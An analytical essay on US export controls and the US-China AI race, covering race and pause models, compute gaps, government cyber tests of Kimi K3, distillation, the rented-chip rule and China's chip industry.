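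Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, so it is not obvious that a state should want to know exactly where its rival stands. By their formulas, two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 have no chance of disaster if neither knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. This is because two teams that discover they are nearly level will race hard. When enmity is lower and capability counts for less, knowing both capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

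Emery-Xu and colleagues show that decisiveness matters here too. States that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In an example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. A clear view of a close rival therefore does the most harm when a government thinks a few months' lead in AI will decide everything.

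When each side knows only its own strength, weaker sides choose less safety. In the Armstrong version with enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses safety of 0.6, and one with half that capability chooses 0.3. This does no harm if the stronger side always wins, but it matters a great deal if the weaker side sometimes wins by luck or if both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes riskier the more the eventual loser's precautions affect the overall danger, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. A control that weakens a rival could therefore make the winner more careful without making the world safer.

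### Would a leader slow down?

A wider lead makes the race safer only if the leader prefers to use the extra time for safety rather than to get further ahead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the development of new capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and other American AI executives soon backed the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when competitors would slow down without a government forcing them to. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

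Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full. Safety knowledge improves at its own steady pace, and once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the "racing" strategy, both firms always develop at full speed. In the "pacing" strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually pauses until it does, unless capability is already too far ahead of safety. Once the firms are level, they advance together, no faster than safety knowledge does.

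Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on the disaster risk. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that safety improves at half of full development speed. If the disaster risk per unit of time is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

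At a risk of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 in the model's units if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so both prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns slightly less than if it had raced at once (0.3396 against 0.3448), because it gains only a brief period of safety and loses its lead. So in this model a lead makes restraint worthwhile only if the leader expects the follower to slow down too once it has caught up. An export control may hold the follower back, but it does not create that expectation and might well weaken it.

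Hidden progress makes pacing harder still. If firms can develop models in secret before releasing them, one that stops pacing gains a lead that its rival can't easily undo. With the same profits and a constant risk of 0.9, the formula in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives a cheating firm 0.34 if its rival notices immediately and up to 0.42 if its rival never does, compared with 0.40 for pacing honestly. Cheating becomes worthwhile if it stays hidden for longer than about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals notice sooner.

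*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology forward, so if both firms stop, both are safe. This model gives some support to the case for a wide lead. In one numerical example, a firm whose rival is stuck at the start of development stops after 1.9 units of development, while two evenly matched firms may continue to about 3.5 units, where the risk of disaster is nearly twice as high. The leader has less reason to continue when its rival is far behind, but it doesn't stop at once because it still profits from a better product.

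If the firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both may go on forever, which makes disaster certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the type that never stops. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate trust it can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

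### How much time does a lead buy?

A six-month lead may allow a pause of more than six months. A follower advances partly by learning from the leader's published results and products, and once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a case in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. The 12-month figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under that assumption, the follower must get 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader.

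One of Gan's results favours chip controls. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. A control that keeps the follower short of compute can more than double the length of a safe pause. Reducing what the follower learns from the leader also lengthens the safe pause.

The time is limited, though, and a leader can use it badly. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes first. Gan also finds that some domestic rules make the leader's programme safer but raise the risk for the world when the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in the process, so the follower catches up just as the systems become most dangerous.

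None of this helps a leader that doesn't know it is ahead. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how a misjudged lead can drive a race. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. This counts against the expectation that a leader will relax once it knows it is ahead.

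Governments could easily make the same mistake today because AI companies have models they haven't released. A government that compares its own companies' internal systems with a rival's released ones will overestimate its lead, while one that fears secret programmes may underestimate it. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and share updates on their internal capabilities, partly so that each can judge how close the other is to a dangerous system. A control that widens the lead could also make it harder to measure, because hostility makes such exchanges harder to arrange.

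The extra time also has to result in safer systems, and even then both sides may respond to better safety by taking bigger risks. In an example from Stafford and colleagues with fairly low enmity (0.3), even the leader can hold back when the most powerful version of the technology has a disaster risk above about 20 percent. Below about 17 percent, both sides deploy it at every stage. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore lead both sides to deploy the technology and could raise the overall danger, though larger improvements would reduce it.

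### A country's lead and a company's lead

A country can be two years ahead of its rival while its leading companies are only weeks apart. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that American companies currently appear more eager and better able than their government to build powerful AI. A company that slows down to test a model still has to worry about its American competitors, however far behind China is.

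*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this domestic race with no foreign competitor. Three companies each decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and finishing first improves its chance of commercial leadership. In the model, they get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the best pace for the three companies jointly would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

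The 18 months and the 75 percent are again assumptions from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of commercial competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore doesn't show that competition makes AI development this fast or this dangerous. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The model is more useful for comparing restraint by one company with restraint by all of them. If a single company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow down only a little and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. If every company raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls to 54 percent, but the companies give up part of the benefit by racing faster.

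Delaying a Chinese competitor by another year doesn't slow the race among American companies, because it doesn't change their positions relative to each other. Export controls might even speed up that race if those companies buy the chips that can no longer be sold to China.

A wide national lead could still help by weakening the usual objection to a binding speed limit, which is that a foreign rival would overtake. This seems to me the better version of the claim that a lead gives a country more time, because it relies on the government, the one actor that can slow all the companies at once. But the government would have to use the opportunity. The voluntary accord that the White House and six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and outside audits but, as Gan points out, not the pace of development.

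## How far have the controls held back Chinese AI?

In 2026 Chinese developers were badly short of chips but still released models within months of the best American ones. How far the controls have held China back therefore depends on whether one measures its companies' compute, the capability of their best models, or the number of users they can serve. China trails the United States by much more in compute than in model capability.

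### Compute

Analysts count AI compute in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's. This probably overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice. Their software is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so developers find it harder to reach the peak speed.

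Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of data centres partly from satellite images. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), that is roughly 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, only about 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has now.

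One site is not a country, and China looks much stronger on electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, or about 43 percent as much. But that includes data centres that do no AI work, and they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. China has the buildings and the power. It lacks good chips to put in them: Huawei makes roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, by the estimate of Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

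None of these figures covers the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese customers rent, and that those customers could rent without a cap, even Nvidia's newest chips. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could therefore use more compute than China had, though nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much more.

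### The best models

The British and American governments tested a leading Chinese model together in July 2026. The testers were the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. They looked only at cyberattack skills. In one test, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, ExploitBench, gave them 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measured how far they could exploit each one. These are the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

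| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 does 60 percent as well as the American models, about a sixth as well, or fails entirely, depending on the row. The gap looks small when a measure gives credit for partial progress and very large when it counts only complete success. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

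The testers call the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public versions of those models refuse more requests, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tested tasks. For an attacker choosing between them, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

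The gap looks much smaller when measured in months. DeepSeek's own researchers estimate that their models trail the best American ones by roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). In the AISI cybersecurity tests that Commey cites, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones by the end of 2025. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier.

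A Chinese model can be only a few months behind the best American models and still score 0 against their 20. The lag is the time since the leaders were as good as the follower is now. It equals the gap in capability divided by the leaders' recent rate of improvement, so a large gap can be a lag of only a few months when the leaders improve quickly. Suppose the best American models could fully exploit none of the 41 flaws in February and 20 of them in July. A Chinese model that exploits none in July is about five months behind, but it is useless for a task that the American models often complete.

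The measured lag also depends on which dates and skills are compared. Comparisons usually run from one public release to another, so they understate the lag if American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do. Cyberattacks may be an unusually weak area for K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain this weakness. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests to write an attack, because refusals give Chinese developers nothing useful to copy.

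### Serving users

A developer trains a model once but needs more compute for every additional user. On 20 July, four days after K3's release, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had surged and it lacked compute. One episode proves little, since an American company might also run short after a popular release. But the shortage goes well beyond Moonshot. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded its supply.

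Suppose training a competitive model takes 60 units of compute. A developer with 100 units then has 40 left to serve users, and a developer with 800 has 740. Their models can be equally good, but the second developer, with eight times as much total compute, has more than 18 times as much left for serving users. A compute shortage should therefore hurt China's ability to serve users before it hurts the quality of its best model.

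Nobody publishes a good direct measure of this capacity. User counts are a poor guide. Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but a company can reach that many people if each asks a few short questions. Long coding tasks and teams of AI agents use far more compute per person, and a developer short of chips has to ration them or charge more.

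Chinese executives have been fairly open about the compute gap. In January 2026, eWeek's story on the gap, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, reported that experts in China's AI industry were playing down the idea that the industry was about to overtake America's. In August, a transcript leaked in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed Huawei's hardware and his company's computing resources. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses the transcript to examine how close China is to training a leading model entirely on Chinese chips. It also treats the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips as needing verification.

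### How a large shortage becomes a short lag

Suppose that a model's capability depends on effective compute, meaning the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of k each year, a follower with R times less hardware who gets g times more out of each chip is behind by

lag in years = log(R/g) / log(k).

If k is 10, a follower with one-fourteenth of the leader's hardware (the ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2) and no advantage in efficiency would be about 14 months behind. To be only three to six months behind, it would have to make up a factor of 4.5 to 8 in some other way. The value of k is an assumption, and if growth were slower, the same hardware shortage would put the follower further behind.

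Chinese companies may not need to close the whole gap with the largest American sites, because no company uses its largest site to train a single model all year. American companies also use their compute to serve users and run experiments, so the gap in compute used to train one model could be much smaller than the gap between the two sides' largest sites.

Chinese developers have also become very efficient. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two or three trillion. If the claim holds up, that is a large efficiency gain. But such gains narrow the gap only if American companies lack them, because a method that both sides use leaves R unchanged. Chinese developers who publish their models and methods give much of this advantage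 away.

Older chips also help, since the H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold to China still work, but their value fades. If American companies double their hardware every year, a fixed Chinese stock that equals half of theirs today will equal an eighth in two years.

Renting chips was probably more important for the newest models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German article citing the technology news site The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. There are also signs of banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers, or 256 chips at the usual eight per server. Moonshot disputes the documents, and 256 chips would be only a small part of what a leading developer needs.

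### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves compute because the rival has already done the trial and error that taught its model to answer well. The developer still has to train a capable model first. It can also learn only from models the rival has released, so distillation is better for staying close behind a leader than for overtaking one.

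In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). The same month Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Distillation is common across the industry and isn't illegal in itself, so they have a point. The American complaint is stronger on contracts, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors.

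Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The only estimate in months comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who reportedly thought their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. In the formula above, with k at 10, that makes distillation equivalent to having 1.8 to 3.2 times as much compute. This is a large benefit, but well below the factor of 4.5 to 8 that the comparison of sites would require. By DeepSeek's estimate, then, distillation can't be the whole explanation, though the official could still be right that it is the largest part.

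Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Moonshot turned to distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore make distillation harder, but they cannot end it while other strong models remain available.

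All these blocks are company decisions, and chip controls do not directly affect them. A Chinese delay in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence about export controls unless it is clear which restriction caused it.

### The rule on rented chips

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if the exporter or seller knows they are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The requirement doesn't apply when online shops and social media companies rent chips for their recommendation systems.

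"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation. KIberblick equates this to about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. That is less than 1 percent of Horinger, so the rule would cover any rental large enough to train a leading model.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company might therefore spread its rentals over many unconnected sites. This would work well enough for serving users, who can each connect to a different site, but it would make training a large model much harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

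The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia bought Nvidia chips for local customers and later rents them to Moonshot, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. But the rule does not appear to apply to data centres inside the United States, because it covers exports and transfers of chips, not the rental itself.

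BIS will also judge applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. It could approve most of them, and then the rule would not slow anyone down. It would mainly give Washington a list of who rents what, which would be valuable because people know so little about these rentals today.

Moonshot takes the rule seriously. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. It has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International. At November's market price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, the top Blackwell chip, that sum would rent about 2,400 of them for a year, several times the new limit. Before the rule appeared, Moonshot was also seeking access to chips held by smaller European cloud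 companies, which the rule also covers, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and a company that is running late has an obvious reason to blame Washington. By November 2027 there should be better evidence:

| What to watch | If the rule bites | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4 | Mid-2027 or later | Around January 2027 |
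| Licences after 17 February 2027 | BIS refuses most large rentals | BIS approves most of them |
| Data centres in Southeast Asia | American customers replace Chinese ones | Chinese companies return through intermediaries |
| Chinese models' lag in repeated government tests | Grows by several months | Stays about the same |

The third row already shows some movement. The Business Times reported that the price of renting a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, and that Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. That drop is small and could have other causes. But if American companies take over those chips, the rule will speed up American AI as well as slow Chinese AI.

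The fourth row is the hardest to interpret because American companies tightened their defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) at about the same time. The two restrictions should have somewhat different effects. A shortage of compute should lead to later and smaller models and more suspended subscriptions, while a loss of distillation should make models weaker for their size, especially at reasoning and coding, where distillation helps most. A developer could easily face both restrictions at once, and outsiders would then struggle to separate their effects.

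### Compared with what?

People who argue that the controls work compare China with what it would be if it could buy chips freely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would have more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory, so three million of them would equal about 37 Horingers. By that comparison, the controls have denied China an enormous amount of computing power. RAND's commentary adds that even when the gap between models is narrow, the United States keeps its advantage in compute, which determines how widely a country can use its models.

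That comparison assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy three million American chips and that the companies could quickly put them all to use. The existing gap also can't all be attributed to the controls, because American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on data centres anyway.

Those who think the controls failed point out that after four years of restrictions, Chinese companies are a few months behind and give their best models away. The Business Times notes that they built competitive models at much lower cost than their American rivals. But this shows that the controls achieved nothing only if Chinese models would be about as good today had Nvidia sold China all the chips it wanted. That could be true if distillation and published research bring any competent follower to within a few months of the leader, whatever hardware it has. However, Moonshot was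 willing to pay $150 million for access to better chips, and it expects to release models half as often without them, which makes it hard to believe that more chips would have made no difference.

The argument that the controls failed is stronger against the controls Washington actually ran than against export controls in general. Supporters can reply that Kimi K3 depended on chips rented abroad, so it shows the effect of a gap in the controls. But Washington left that gap open for four years, so what it allowed is part of the policy's results.

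## Have the controls made China build its own chips faster?

The controls have probably sped up China's chip industry, mainly by giving Chinese factories and data centres a reason to buy from it. But the industry was already growing, and nobody has measured how much of its growth since 2022 the controls caused. That would require estimating how much Chinese chipmakers would be producing today if the US had never imposed restrictions. The Chinese government had already planned a chip industry in 2014, so output might have risen anyway, but the plan might also have failed without the controls.

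### Plans older than the controls

China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and the next year it announced Made in China 2025, a wider programme to replace foreign technology. CSIS estimates that about $150 billion of public money has gone into the chip effort. China aimed for its companies to supply 70 percent of the chips the country uses by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent.

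These plans helped cause the controls. According to CEPA's *Export Controls: The Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield*, policymakers in Washington saw Made in China 2025 as a threat to American technological leadership. Congress then passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies to restrict. BIS put the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List that October and added Huawei in May 2019. So controls and Chinese chipmaking grew together partly because Washington was reacting to Beijing.

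Open trade had been helping China too. The Congressional Research Service notes that before 2018 American firms could sell China products and services from across the chip supply chain, which earned them revenue but also let China develop some competitive capabilities. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* makes a similar point about solar panels and electric cars, where China rose without comparable controls to provoke it. It cites a report that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees now work for Chinese competitors. With free access to American technology, China might have built a strong chip industry by learning from its suppliers instead of replacing them.

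### What changed afterwards

The best evidence that the controls mattered comes from chipmaking tools. State support for Chinese toolmakers began in 2014, but when the controls tightened they still had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market, because few chip factories wanted their machines. Their share was 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, according to CSIS. In etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip, it reached 40 percent. The toolmakers had government money all along, but after 2022 they also gained customers who feared losing their foreign suppliers.

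If the toolmakers' share would otherwise have stayed at 10 to 15 percent, the controls, together with any new subsidies and purchasing rules, added 20 to 25 points. If it would have reached the official target of 30 percent anyway, the controls added only 5 points. But the target is a poor guide to what would have happened, because China badly missed its target for chips as a whole.

Some other figures in this debate are much weaker evidence of the controls' effect. China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 percent in 2022, which CSIS links to the new rules. But those rules began in October 2022, so to cause the whole fall they would have had to cut the last quarter's output by roughly 40 percent. China's capacity to make older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, but most of that period came before the rules, which were aimed at advanced chips.

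For AI chips, the change in market share is enormous. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026:

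| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI chips shipped in China | about 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei AI chips shipped in China | over 300,000 | 572,000 |

(The first figure follows from IDC's statement that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent.)

Chinese chipmakers' market share can rise simply because imports fall. Nvidia shipped over 500,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 272,000 more. If Nvidia had matched its 2025 shipments and everyone else had sold what they did, Nvidia's share would have been about 48 percent instead of 34. Still, Chinese suppliers did grow. Huawei nearly doubled its shipments, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also shipped more than before. But counting chips makes Chinese companies look stronger than they are, because their chips are generally less powerful.

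### Designing chips and making them

Chinese companies are much better at designing AI chips than at manufacturing them. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 units of its Zhenwu 810E, which it claims is comparable to Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. But a designer needs a factory, and the tool controls have so far kept Chinese factories from moving beyond the 7-nanometre generation. (Smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips.)

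According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules were meant to stop China from designing high-end chips as well as making them. But cutting Chinese buyers off from foreign chips gives Huawei customers, even as restrictions on tools limit what it can sell them.

By 2026, manufacturing capacity limited Chinese chip production more than demand did. Huawei had more orders for AI chips than it could fill, so gaining another customer who couldn't buy from Nvidia could not immediately raise Huawei's output. Extra orders might still help it raise money or justify new factories. But the claim that denying China chips speeds up its own production was probably truer in 2023, when Chinese chipmakers still lacked customers, than it is now.

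A breakthrough in tools would change this. Chinese toolmakers have probably made most of their gains in tools for older generations of chips. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain furnaces on the 28-nanometre lines of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that factories use to print the very fine patterns on the most advanced chips. Former ASML engineers have reportedly built one in a Shenzhen laboratory, using parts from older ASML machines. Even if it works, it is still some way from being able to run in a factory every day. Zhejiang province aims to design and make chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years.

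Chinese developers are already using Huawei's Ascend chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also published the software it uses for this, which should make it easier for other companies to switch. But answering users' questions is less demanding than training a leading model. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia still dominated training in July even though Chinese companies had over half the market.

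### The H20 and H200

The sale of Nvidia's H200 in 2026 gave China a chance to go back to buying American chips, and Beijing took up only part of the offer.

Washington restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, approved them in August, and opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. The H200s had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its 25 percent payment as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

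By then the Chinese government was telling companies to avoid American chips unless they were absolutely necessary, and it was reportedly planning to cap imports. It relaxed this policy somewhat in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply for a limited number of H200s if they explained why they needed them. The total might be under 200,000, compared with three million chips in CFR's scenario. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips but was still committed to self-sufficiency.

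On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in the first half of the year must therefore have been other models.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August. Their American licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each but required most of them to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia told investors that month to expect no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*), but then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter.

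On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, and it again left China out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The August forecast had turned out to be wrong, so the new one doesn't prove that sales are over. The halt is also hard to attribute to Beijing, because Huang had resigned the week before and BIS had just issued its rule on rented chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement between the two governments.

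Critics of the controls can argue that Washington's reversal on the H20 made Beijing wary of relying on American chips. On this view, the damage is permanent, because the offer of a better chip did not restore China's trust in American supply.

The other reading is that Beijing would have protected its chipmakers anyway. It had wanted a domestic industry since 2014, and by 2026 that industry could supply about half the market, so Beijing no longer needed an American threat to justify favouring local chips. If so, relaxing the controls would give China more compute without making it more dependent on American chips.

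Beijing's behaviour in early 2026 fits both readings. But Chinese companies must still have wanted Nvidia's chips, or Beijing would not have needed to restrict purchases. Four years of controls had not persuaded them to prefer Huawei's. This weakens the idea that the controls changed Chinese buyers' habits, at least for AI chips, and suggests that government pressure accounts for much of the shift. Beijing's limits also weaken the case for selling chips to keep China dependent.

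### What happened to companies on the restricted lists

Several studies compare companies subject to American restrictions with similar companies that were not. These comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect than national totals, although most of the restrictions studied came before October 2022.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues collected every Chinese addition to three BIS lists, including the Entity List, and used supply-chain data to find the American companies that lost customers. They compared each of these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry that exported to unlisted Chinese customers, from three years before the listing to three years after.

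After a listing, the Chinese companies lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers from third countries also earned more. For years some large Chinese companies bought chipmaking machines from ASML that the United States would not let its own firms sell, until the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

The restrictions also affected more trade than Washington intended. American suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared new controls, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one. Unlisted Chinese companies therefore also had reason to look for domestic suppliers.

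This is good evidence that controls lead Chinese companies to buy at home. But the data count supplier relationships, so they don't show whether the new supplier's product is as good as the old supplier's, or whether the new supplier did any new research.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) used patents to study how being put on the Entity List affected Chinese firms' research. They found 182 listed Chinese firms in a global patent database and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. Listing cut a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for quality, measured by citations from later patents.

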